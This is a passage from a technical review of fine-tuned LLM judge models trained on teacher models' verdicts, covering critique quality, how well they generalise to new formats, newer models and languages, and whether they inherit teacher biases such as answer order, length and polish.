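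GPT-4 scored all the models' critiques generously. Its average score for Alpaca meant that the critiques judged the answer correctly, but people found that most of them judged it wrongly. GPT-4 also scored SelFee above Shepherd, although it had narrowly preferred Shepherd when comparing the two side by side. Wang and colleagues attributed this to SelFee's habit of making minor, general suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already has plenty. GPT-4 rewarded such suggestions, but people rarely did. Wang and colleagues recommended using GPT-4 only for side-by-side comparisons.

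GPT-4 can also give a critic a lower score for catching a factual error that GPT-4 itself misses. In one case, only Shepherd caught an error in an answer, and the other critics called the answer correct. GPT-4 missed the error too, so it gave Shepherd a low score and the others high ones.

### When the grader knows where the faults are

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this in *CriticEval* by giving the grader a reference critique. They collected answers to nine kinds of task, including translation, summarising, chat, maths and code, and selected answers of low, medium and high quality. GPT-4-turbo drafted a critique of each answer. For maths and code, its prompt included the correct solution. People then reviewed and revised the drafts. GPT-4 scored other models' critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference critique's score fixed at 8.

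They checked the grader, GPT-4-turbo, against three human experts. On the development set, its ratings of critiques had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' ratings when it had the reference and 0.47 when it didn't. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with one another. The comparisons of Auto-J and Shepherd had used GPT-4 without a reference.

The table shows the quality of each model's critiques and the correlation between its scores for the answers and people's scores.

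| Critic | Quality of critique (1 to 10) | Correlation of its scores with people's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 7.84 | 0.64 |
| InternLM2-20B, an open general model | 6.03 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.21 | 0.51 |
| Auto-J 13B | 4.21 | 0.36 |
| UltraCM 13B, another critic trained on GPT-4's critiques | 4.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 4.12 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 3.70 | 0.31 |

Training on GPT-4's critiques raised Auto-J's score to half a point above that of Llama-2-Chat 13B, the model it started from, and slightly above that of a model five times its size. But this closed only about an eighth of the gap between Llama-2-Chat 13B and GPT-4-turbo, and by early 2024 a general open model with 20 billion parameters was already far ahead of Auto-J. UltraCM is another case where better critiques did not bring better verdicts. It wrote better critiques than Llama-2-Chat 13B, but its scores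 tracked people's less closely.

#### Why the results disagree

In Li and colleagues' test, people preferred Auto-J's critiques in 117 comparisons and GPT-3.5's in 43, with the rest tied. In *CriticEval*, GPT-3.5 scores one point higher than Auto-J. Four differences between the tests probably explain the opposite results.

Some graders had a reference and others did not. A grader without one has to find any errors the critique missed, which takes as much work as critiquing the answer itself, so a long, specific list of faults makes a good impression. A reference makes missed errors obvious, and Lan and colleagues found that the models' critiques most often failed by overlooking errors and by giving poor suggestions, or none, for fixing them.

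The tasks also differed. Maths and code make up four of the nine tasks in *CriticEval*, and the average critique scored 3.19 on those four, against 4.92 on the other five. Only 32 of Li and colleagues' 232 answers were to exam questions or coding tasks. On those 32, Auto-J's lead over GPT-3.5 in people's preferences shrank to 14 wins and 11 losses. With a mix of tasks like *CriticEval*'s, Auto-J would have lost much of its overall lead.

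A critic's results also depend on the quality of the answers it critiques. In its own test, Auto-J critiqued only the losing answer of each pair, and a critic that always finds fault is seldom wrong about a losing answer. Lan and colleagues included good answers, for which such a critic invents faults, such as the supposedly missing cooking times for the salmon.

The last difference is the teacher. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, so its score of 7.84 partly reflects its similarity to its own drafts. It is also a later model than the GPT-4 that taught Auto-J. The gap between student and teacher is therefore less certain than it appears in the table, but this doesn't explain why Auto-J also scored below GPT-3.5 and InternLM2. *CriticEval* is still the better guide to whether a critique finds what is wrong, because the human preferences in the earlier tests mostly measure whether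 a critique looks useful to someone who hasn't already identified the faults.

### Right place, wrong reason

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count of right verdicts with wrong reasons. They had open-weight models judge agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools. Some agents handled customer service for a shop and others analyzed data in code. For each step, the judge wrote a critique and said whether the step contained an error. Three professional data scientists then checked each flagged error. They could see the whole run, while the judge saw only the run up to that step.

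| Judge | Critiques checked | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Not an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

The three judges gave the right verdict about three quarters of the time, and the right verdict for the right reason about half of the time. Of the 844 flags that pointed to a real error, 289 (34%) came with a poor explanation. The share was still about 31% for the two better judges. More reasoning effort helped GPT-OSS-120B mainly by removing false alarms.

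Some of the false alarms came from the prompt, which told the judge to report an error if any aspect of the step was incorrect, inefficient or unnecessary. The counts leave out errors that no judge flagged, because checking every step would have taken the annotators far longer. But they show that one judge can find more errors than another with similar precision. On the same runs, GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly flagged and explained 250 errors, compared with 148 for Qwen3-235B.

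These judges are large general models given a prompt, and they were not trained to imitate a teacher's critiques. But a team might now choose such a model as an open teacher. If a third of the correct flags come with poor reasons, a filter that keeps every record with a correct verdict, as Auto-J's did, would pass those reasons on to the student. Pisupati and colleagues propose using their labels to train a second judge to pick out the good critiques, which would address this problem directly.

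### Does a better critique lead to a better answer?

Many teams want critiques to improve answers, and for that purpose a critique is good if the revised answer is better. When a judge only supplies a reward for training, the model being trained never sees the critique, so the text matters only through its effect on the verdict. Even then, the accuracy of the verdicts doesn't fully predict how good the trained model will be. Zhang and colleagues found that letting a judge rate each rubric item from 0 to 10, instead of answering true or false, gave better-trained models in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings, yet they led to better models in seven of eight comparisons. Finer scores produce fewer ties between answers, and the model learns nothing from ties.

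The critiques also brought no clear advantage in choosing the best of several finished answers. Li and colleagues had Auto-J pick the best of 32 answers to each question. When the answers came from Llama-2-Chat 7B, GPT-4 gave Auto-J's picks an average score of 8.34, against 8.42 for the scalar reward model's picks. For answers from Vicuna 7B, the averages were 7.97 and 7.94.

The text of a critique matters when a model uses it to revise an answer. In *CriticEval*, Lan and colleagues had two open models revise answers using critiques of different quality. On maths and code, InternLM2-20B corrected 7.2% of the answers with critiques from Llama-2-Chat 70B, 10.3% with critiques from InternLM2-20B and 50.5% with the reference critiques. Llama-2-Chat 70B corrected 5.3%, 12.5% and 42.3% with the same critiques, in the same order. The gain from the reference critiques may overstate the effect of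 a good critique, because GPT-4 had the correct solution when it drafted them, and some may reveal it.

A poor critique can make a revised answer worse. Across all the models that Lan and colleagues evaluated, the average success rate on maths and code was 14.4% when a model revised its answer without a critique and 13.0% when it used its own critique. On translation, chat and the other open-ended tasks, the models' own critiques raised the average score of the revised answers slightly, from 5.16 to 5.48, while the reference critiques raised it to 7.12.

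Zhang and colleagues got better results in 2026 with newer judges on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Their judge read the answer and the rubric, picked one to three points to improve from a list of eight, and then wrote advice without access to the rubric. One revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and Qwen3-30B gave more useful advice than GPT-OSS-20B every time. These gains were measured against the first answers, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the advice. The judge's choice of points also carried some information from the rubric, and users' questions usually don't come with one.

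## Do distilled judges hold up on new formats, tasks and newer models?

Distilled judges lose much of their accuracy when the format or task differs from their training data, and less when they grade answers from newer models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of the 2023 judges (JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus) on one another's test sets.

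### Four judges on each other's tests

Three of the test sets contain pairs of answers, and for these the table gives the percentage of verdicts that match the labels. Prometheus's test set contains single answers, so its column gives the correlation with the target scores on rubrics that Prometheus had not seen.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
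| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.384 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.386 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.591 |
| Prometheus 13B, choosing directly | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.869 |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.869 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.743 |

Changing the format lowered performance the most. When Prometheus had to choose between two answers, it did worse than random guessing on the JudgeLM and PandaLM tests. Having it score each answer and comparing the scores recovered much of the loss, but it still trailed GPT-3.5 on both. The two judges trained only on pairs did badly on single answers. Auto-J, which Li and colleagues trained on both formats, did much better on single answers, but it is also a larger model.

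Moving to another test in the same format cost less. JudgeLM scored 14 points lower on PandaLM's test than on its own, but GPT-4 also dropped by 8 points, so part of the loss comes from a harder test. (GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, while people labelled PandaLM's.)

On multi-turn MT-Bench conversations, the four judges reached 48.7% to 55.2% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. All four judges were trained on single questions and answers, which may explain the gap. But without single-turn scores from the same benchmark, the gap could equally reflect their general weakness.

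Huang and colleagues also asked the judges about one quality at a time. On the three parts of HaluEval, GPT-4 was right 72% to 85% of the time and Auto-J 53% to 63%. The 7B Prometheus was right 45% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. This is a poor result for a judge promoted mainly for letting users supply their own criteria. Prometheus had scored well on new rubrics, but those were much like its training rubrics, so the test was fairly easy.

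### Does fine-tuning turn a judge into a classifier?

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had reduced these judges to task-specific classifiers, which pick a label from a fixed list and can't follow new instructions. Some of the judges' behaviour fits this description. When told to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual output and wrote no reasoning first. Auto-J and Prometheus did slightly worse in all eight comparisons when their general prompts were replaced with ones about invented facts or toxicity.

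To test the idea, the team trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna 7B, which wrote its verdicts as text. The second was the same model with a new final layer that returns only a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, which is about a twentieth of Vicuna's size and reads text but doesn't generate it.

| Model | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
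|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, writing text | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.815 |
| Vicuna, label or score only | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.831 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.813 |

The ability to write text made almost no difference, and the tiny DeBERTa did about as well as the others on three of the four tests. Huang and colleagues suggested that it did badly on Auto-J's test because many of the texts there exceed DeBERTa's 512-token limit.

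The two Vicuna models also gave very similar scores on Prometheus's test. Their scores correlated at 0.961 with each other, but only at about 0.63 with GPT-4's. Each model's scores correlated at a little over 0.8 with the target scores. If their errors were independent, the two models would correlate with each other at about 0.8 × 0.8, or less than 0.7, so they must have shared most of their errors. They may have learned the same superficial cues, but the mismatch between GPT-4's answers and their target scores would also explain this, because it would push every competent model off target in the same direction.

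The experiment therefore shows that these test sets don't require a model that can write. It doesn't show that a judge trained to write has lost everything else it knew, because a classifier and a real judge could score the same on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. Two of the team's own results also count against such a complete loss. On SALAD-Bench, a safety test, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J could still use some new instructions. The team also treated the judges' failure to benefit from worked examples in the prompt as a sign of this loss, but adding such examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 75.8% to 64.9%.

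Narrow training data seems to explain poor generalisation better than fine-tuning does. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples in five formats, including comparing pairs, giving single scores and finding a wrong step in a solution. The 20B version scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B, the model it started from, on all eight benchmarks. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) likewise attributes poor generalisation to training judges for specific prompts.

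### Passing the doubtful cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues' remedy, CascadedEval, keeps the student for the cases it is sure about and sends the rest to GPT-4. To measure how sure it is, the program calculates the average entropy of the student's output:

H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v at position t, and T is the length of the output. If the student gives nearly all the probability to one token at each position, H is close to zero. If it splits the probability between "A" and "B", H is higher. The program subtracts the entropy of the base model on the same case, which leaves the confidence that came from fine-tuning.

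The team sent the less confident half of each test set to GPT-4. The scores below are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | SALAD-Bench | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B alone | 82.8 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 69.7 |
| JudgeLM 7B with GPT-4 | 96.4 | 84.5 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 77.5 |
| Auto-J 13B alone | 72.8 | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 69.1 |
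| Auto-J 13B with GPT-4 | 93.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 57.7 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 98.8 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 78.9 |

The combination came within two points of GPT-4's average at half the API cost. Much of that performance comes from GPT-4 judging half the cases. Sending GPT-4 a random half would be expected to give JudgeLM an average of 74.3, so choosing cases by confidence added about three points. Subtracting the base model's entropy barely helped in the team's own comparison, and it requires running a second model on every case.

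This approach has other drawbacks. Half of the texts still go to an outside company, unless a large open-weight model takes GPT-4's place. A team that judges answers as they arrive also can't rank a whole test set by confidence, so it would need a fixed cut-off.

### Judging models newer than the training data

A judge is trained on answers from the models available at the time. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models improve. They collected answers from nine open models, which they split into a weak group, mostly older, and a strong group, mostly newer. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, the weak models solved 17% to 26% and the strong ones 42% to 50%.

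Each test item pairs a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge can't succeed by recognising a better model's style. GPT-4o, the teacher, judged each training pair several times, and the known answer showed which of its judgments were correct. The team trained three students in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning used only the correct judgments.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the student to make a correct judgment more probable than an incorrect one.
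- A joint method combined the two.

The score is consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders. Random guessing gets 25%.

Write A(s, t) for the accuracy on answers from group t of a judge trained on answers from group s. Singh and colleagues defined:

- future-proofing = A(weak, strong) − A(weak, weak)
- refresh advantage = A(strong, strong) − A(weak, strong)
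- backward-compatibility = A(strong, weak) − A(weak, weak)

The table shows the results of the joint method on maths questions that the judges had not seen in training.

| Student | Trained on answers from | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No training | 30.8 | 27.8 |
| | Weak models | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| | Strong models | 57.6 | 59.3 |
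| Ministral-8B | No training | 33.8 | 29.1 |
| | Weak models | 56.7 | 53.3 |
| | Strong models | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | No training | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| | Weak models | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| | Strong models | 68.5 | 71.1 |

For Mistral-24B, future-proofing is 65.2 − 71.4 = −6.2, the refresh advantage is 5.9 and backward-compatibility is −2.9. Future-proofing was negative for all three students under every training method, averaging −3.6. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that judges don't generalise to newer models. But the untrained models also did worse on the strong models' answers, by 3.5 points on average. Strong models probably make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to spot, so future-proofing as defined here is a poor measure of ageing.

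The refresh advantage is a fairer measure because it compares two judges on the same answers. It averaged 4.1 points and was positive in all nine cases. Backward-compatibility averaged −1.1, so retraining on new answers gains more on new models than it loses on old ones. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the changes were mostly in the same direction but smaller.

#### Which training choices helped

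Training on examples of wrong judgments, as DPO does, helped a great deal. After Mistral-24B was trained on the weak models' answers, its accuracy on the strong models' answers rose from 38.0% to 46.6% with supervised fine-tuning and to 65.4% with DPO. Ministral-8B showed a similar pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B did better with supervised fine-tuning than with DPO (41.9% against 33.9%) and reached 55.3% only with the joint method.

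Fresh training data helped less with supervised fine-tuning, where it added at most 2.0 points, than with DPO, where it added 4.3 to 7.0. Singh and colleagues wrote that larger judges gain more from fresh data, citing a 7.6-point gain for Mistral-24B with DPO. But their table of raw scores shows a 4.4-point gain for that model and method, and a 7.6-point gain for the much smaller Ministral-8B with the joint method.

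They then tried a cheaper option, in which a judge trained with DPO on the weak models' answers trains for one more pass on the strong models' answers. They concluded that this removes most of the advantage of retraining from scratch. Their raw scores on the strong models' answers don't support that:

| Student, trained with DPO | Weak answers only | Weak answers, then strong | Strong answers only |
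|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

The extra pass gained 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, but every judge remained about four points behind one trained from scratch on the strong models' answers. The near-zero figures appear to be the gains over the original judge, though the team read them as a vanishing advantage. For now, the evidence favours full retraining.

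### New questions

Singh and colleagues also tested judges on new answers to questions from the training set and on answers to new questions. Mistral-24B, trained with the joint method on the strong models' answers, scored 81.3% on the training questions and 71.1% on the new ones, the largest drop in the study. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so the drop comes from training. For the training questions, the judge was trained on GPT-4o's reasoning about which answer is right, and it probably memorized some of that reasoning.

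Still, 71.1% on new questions is far above the untrained model's 38.0%, so most of what the judge learned carries over. Supervised fine-tuning usually produced the smallest drops, but those judges had learned the least. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will overestimate its performance, even if every answer is new.

### New languages

Pombal and colleagues tested their judges on English questions from RewardBench and on translations of them into 23 languages. Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained on English data, scored 72.1% in English and 67.3% in translation. The drop came mostly from a base model that was weak in other languages, rather than from English-only training. With the same English training data, a student built on Mistral 7B fell from 70.8% in English to 64.5% in translation, while one built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.7% and 78.2%.

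Training data in more languages helped on harder tests. The table gives accuracy on MM-Eval, a test written mostly by native speakers, and rank correlation with human rankings of literary translations. All five judges are based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | MM-Eval | Literary translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 0.18 |
| English only | 64.6% | 0.28 |
| English plus translated data in three languages | 62.8% | 0.22 |
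| English plus original data in three languages | 64.8% | 0.32 |
| Full M-Prometheus data | 69.7% | 0.44 |

Training M-Prometheus on machine-translated English data made it worse than leaving that data out. Having the teacher write new examples in each language worked better, and the full training data also included examples of graded translations. M-Prometheus trained on only six languages but was tested on more than 20, so part of its judging skill carries over to languages it never trained on. The team kept the critiques in English and checked only the verdicts in other languages.

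Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 72 languages in *mR3*, with the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B as teacher. They kept an example only if the teacher was right in three set-ups: with everything in English, with the instructions and rubric in the target language, and with its reasoning in that language too. They report that their 14B student performs about as well as the teacher. Their 20 annotators often preferred the students' reasoning to that of earlier judges, even in languages absent from the training data. But the filter removes the examples on which the teacher struggles with the language, which may be the ones a student most needs for less common languages.

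### Long reasoning and agent transcripts

General judges can fail completely when they evaluate agents' work. Xu and colleagues compared specialised judges on JudgeBench and on When2Call, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct use of a software tool. They report consistent accuracy, for which guessing scores 25%.

| Judge | JudgeBench | When2Call |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-32B | 54.3 | 23.9 |
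| Atla Selene 8B | 21.1 | 56.0 |
| CompassJudger-32B | 54.6 | 51.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no judge training | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 76.7 |

RM-R1 did reasonably well on JudgeBench but was no better than guessing on tool use. FARE's training data included tool calls with planted errors, so its high score on tool use shows the value of covering a task in training, not that judges generalise to new ones. Adding a task later can take little extra training. Another 15,000 pairs about code raised FARE-20B's score for judging the quality of test cases by 10.5 points.

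Judges of long solutions also depend on what their training covered. On ProcessBench, where the judge must find the wrong step in a worked maths solution, FARE-8B scored 63.5, up from 38.3 before its main training, which included step-by-step maths data. For full agent runs, the best evidence for a distilled judge is still OS-Shepherd-9B, which was trained on such runs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on the work of research agents, but the open-weight judges it lists are all general models.

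### Which failures come from imitating a teacher?

Most of the failures above would affect any small fine-tuned judge. RM-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning and still failed on an unfamiliar task. Untrained models also lose accuracy when judging stronger models' answers, and the language gap depends mainly on the base model. Small general judges are also uneven. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose from 71.4% to 94.6% when it could reason at length instead of answering within ten tokens. On maths, most of the judges did better with quick verdicts.

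Imitation explains why some students look better than they are. All three of Huang and colleagues' new models, including the tiny DeBERTa, beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's test because the labels there come from what GPT-4 was instructed to write. Imitation also narrows the training data. Singh and colleagues dropped every pair on which GPT-4o never reached the right verdict, so their students got no training on the pairs that were too hard for the teacher.

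Training without a teacher changes this limit but doesn't remove it. For FARE, Xu and colleagues had the student write four judgments of each example and trained it on a correct one, which avoids copying another model's text. They discarded the example when all four were wrong, so the hard cases the student could learn from depended on its own ability.

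## Do students inherit their teachers' biases?

A student that copies its teacher's verdicts should also copy their biases, but tests so far only partly support this. JudgeLM favoured the first answer in a pair, while its teacher, GPT-4, favoured the second. Polished wrong answers fooled student judges from 2023 far more often than they fooled GPT-4, which is hard to explain by copying alone.

### Why copying should preserve a bias

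Write the teacher's score for an answer as

t = q + b + e

where q is the answer's quality, b is the bias (a tilt that depends on something other than quality) and e is random noise, which changes from one grading to the next and averages zero. Suppose a teacher adds half a point to every long answer, and its noise has a standard deviation of one point. Nobody could see the tilt in a single score, because the noise is usually larger. But take 10,000 records, half of them with long answers. If long and short answers are equally good, the teacher's noise leaves a random error of only √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02 points in the difference between the two averages. The half point is 25 times that.

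The student can't learn to predict the noise because nothing in the input determines it. It can learn to predict q + b, which is the prediction with the smallest average error. Training on many examples therefore averages out the noise but keeps the bias b.

As a result, a student can be more accurate than its teacher and still have all of its bias. If quality also has a standard deviation of one point and is unrelated to length, the teacher's scores correlate with quality at 1/√(1 + 1 + 0.0625) = 0.70, where 0.0625 is the variance that the tilt adds. A student that learned q + b perfectly would reach 1/√(1 + 0.0625) = 0.97.

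The same student can also look more biased than its teacher. Given two equally good answers, one long and one short, the teacher picks the long one only about 64% of the time, because the noise in its scores often outweighs its half-point bias toward length. The student has no noise, so it picks the long one every time. Real students fall in between, because they learn a probability for each score, and sampling from those probabilities brings back some of the noise.

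### What the argument assumes

A student can inherit its teacher's bias only if that bias is present in the training data. The Feedback Collection, for example, matched response lengths across scores, which left almost no relation between length and score for Prometheus to learn.

The argument also depends on the student being unbiased before training, but Llama-2 and Vicuna had biases of their own, which a few thousand training records may not remove.

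Finally, the same bias can change more verdicts in a student that is worse than its teacher at judging quality. Suppose a correct answer is 2 points better than a polished wrong one, and both models add half a point for polish. The teacher still prefers the correct answer by 1.5 points. A student that detects only a tenth of the difference in quality gives the correct answer 0.2 points more for quality and the wrong one 0.5 more for polish, so it chooses the wrong one. A weak student could even learn to favor polish from an unbiased teacher. If the better answer is also the more polished one in 80 of 100 training pairs, a student that can't check facts can match 80% of the teacher's verdicts by choosing the more polished answer.

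Training data can be designed to keep a student from inheriting its teacher's biases, most easily when the bias is toward an answer's position. Suppose a teacher picks the first answer in 60 of 100 close pairs. If the training data also includes a reversed copy of each pair, with the verdict adjusted to match, as Auto-J's did, the first answer wins 60 of the originals and 40 of the copies. That is exactly half, so a student gains nothing by favouring a position. Some verdicts are still wrong, but they no longer favour one position overall, so the bias has become noise. Length bias has no similar fix, because a long answer can't be made short without rewriting it. Developers have to match the lengths, as Kim and colleagues did, or add examples in which the longer answer loses.

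### Answer order

Zhu and colleagues measured order bias in the teacher and the students. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed to favour the first answer shown and how often it changed to favour the second. The lean is the difference between the two.

| Judge | Changed in favour of the first | Changed in favour of the second | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
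| GPT-4 | 6.10% | 8.10% | 2.00 to the second |
| Plain 7B student, 3,500 examples | 19.83% | 6.72% | 13.11 to the first |
| Plain 7B student, 100,000 examples | 12.31% | 5.07% | 7.24 to the first |
| Plain 33B student, 100,000 examples | 6.85% | 5.22% | 1.63 to the first |
| Finished 33B JudgeLM | 5.55% | 3.09% | 2.46 to the first |

Across 5,000 pairs, GPT-4's bias is too large to be chance. The students' bias is in the opposite direction, so it can't have come from GPT-4's verdicts. It most likely came from Vicuna, the model they started from. Training on more GPT-4 data moved the students closer to GPT-4's near-neutral judgments, as expected, but none of them became biased in the same direction as GPT-4.

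With 3,500 training examples, adding copies with the answer order reversed cut the 7B student's bias toward the first answer from 13.11 to 9.57 points, so most of it remained. The bias doubled to 26.63 points when a student trained without reference answers received one at test time.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the judge compares two replies to a request to categorise four flowers. One reply labels each flower as a shrub, an annual or a perennial, and the other repeats the list. The student gave 8 to whichever reply came first and 6 to the other. When the bare list came first, the critique praised it for "correctly categorizing the flowers" and criticised the other reply for using categories uncommon in horticulture. JudgeLM gives its scores before writing the critique, so the critique justified scores that the order had already determined. After training with copies in which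 the reply order was reversed, the student gave the labelled reply 8 and the list 2 in both orders, although one critique still mixed up which assistant had written which reply.

For Auto-J, Li and colleagues reported only consistency when the order of the responses was swapped. Auto-J was consistent 83.4% of the time, against 85.9% for GPT-4 and 48.6% for Llama-2-Chat 13B, the model Auto-J was trained from. Training therefore removed most of the base model's inconsistency, probably in large part because the data included reversed copies. But a consistency rate doesn't show which position a judge favours, so these figures can't show whether Auto-J's remaining order bias resembles GPT-4's.

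### Length and polish

Huang and colleagues used LLMBar to test the 2023 judges for superficial preferences. Each pair in its four adversarial sets contains a correct answer and an incorrect one that reads better, for example because it is longer or more fluent.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial sets, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0% | 23.1% to 46.8% |
| PandaLM 7B | 59.0% | 16.5% to 42.6% |
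| Auto-J 13B | 70.0% | 20.9% to 46.8% |
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 17.4% to 32.6% |
| DeBERTa, a small classifier | 62.0% | 26.9% to 55.3% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 93.5% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

The four judges did worse than guessing on every adversarial set. They chose the better-looking wrong answer in 53% to 84% of pairs, while GPT-4 did so in 23% to 36%. This GPT-4 is a later version than the one that taught the judges, so the gap between them and their actual teacher may be smaller. The judges may have inherited some of this preference from GPT-4, but they can't have inherited all of it.

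Huang and colleagues suggested that a model that has learned to write fluent, wordy text may also prefer such text when it judges. They pointed out that DeBERTa, which doesn't generate text, beat all four judges on every adversarial set. But two of those leads were under four points, and DeBERTa scored below 50% on three of the sets. So a model that can't write evidently learns to favour polish too, which fits the idea of a shortcut in the training data.

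Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested more judges on 12 kinds of bias. They took pairs of answers in which humans had preferred one, and changed each pair so that the bias favoured the worse answer. For most kinds, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote the worse answer to add a feature such as length, emphatic wording or invented authority, and rewrote the better one to remove it. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better answer was still better. Their main measure is the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

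| Judge | Accuracy before the change | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts that turned wrong | The same, for length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 53.4% | 42.7% | 31.6% | 59.1% |
| Auto-J 13B | 65.6% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 73.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.1% | 46.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.1% | 47.6% | 35.2% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 78.5% | 11.8% | 22.5% |

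The share of correct verdicts that turned wrong reflects noise as well as bias. If a judge tossed a coin, half of its correct verdicts would turn wrong even with no bias. The fall in accuracy measures bias better, because random changes turn about as many wrong verdicts right as right verdicts wrong. Accuracy fell by 20 points or more for Auto-J and Prometheus 2, and by about 11 for JudgeLM, which was already close to chance.

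Prometheus 2 was trained on answers of matched length, yet half of its correct verdicts turned wrong when the worse answer became the longer one. Matching the lengths seems to have left the base model's own length bias in place. Adding specific figures and technical terms to the worse answer turned 75.1% of Auto-J's correct verdicts wrong. This fits its critiques, which often include requests for more detail.

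Zhou and colleagues did not test GPT-4, the teacher of all three students, so their figures show that the students are heavily biased but not how much of that bias they inherited.

### The teacher's own answers

A judge model trained on GPT-4's judgments, such as JudgeLM, might also favour answers that GPT-4 wrote. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had JudgeLM compare GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 won 59.0% of the comparisons, GPT-3.5 won 16.2%, and the rest were ties. They then examined 500 of GPT-4's wins and found that its answer was more accurate, detailed and relevant in 482 of them. They concluded that quality, rather than favouritism, explained the result.

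This is only partly reassuring. The test didn't include GPT-4 as a judge, so it can't compare the student's bias with GPT-4's. GPT-4 was also much stronger than the model it was compared with, so a judge that gave its answers an extra half point would have picked most of the same winners. Comparing GPT-4's answers with equally good ones from another company's model would have been a harder test.

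#### Preference leakage

The bias can extend beyond the teacher's own text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Auto-J's) tested whether judges favour models trained on the judge's own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, teaching it to answer questions rather than to judge. The three large models then judged the small ones against each other on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

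Write W(i, k) for the win rate that judge k gives to the small model trained on model i's answers. For two large models i and j, the leakage score is

PLS = ½ × [(W(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (W(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ]

where Aᵢ is the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j), and Aⱼ is the average of W(j, j) and W(j, i). Suppose GPT-4o says that the model trained on its answers wins 60% of the time, and Gemini says that the same model wins 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own trainee to the same degree, the leakage score is 20%.

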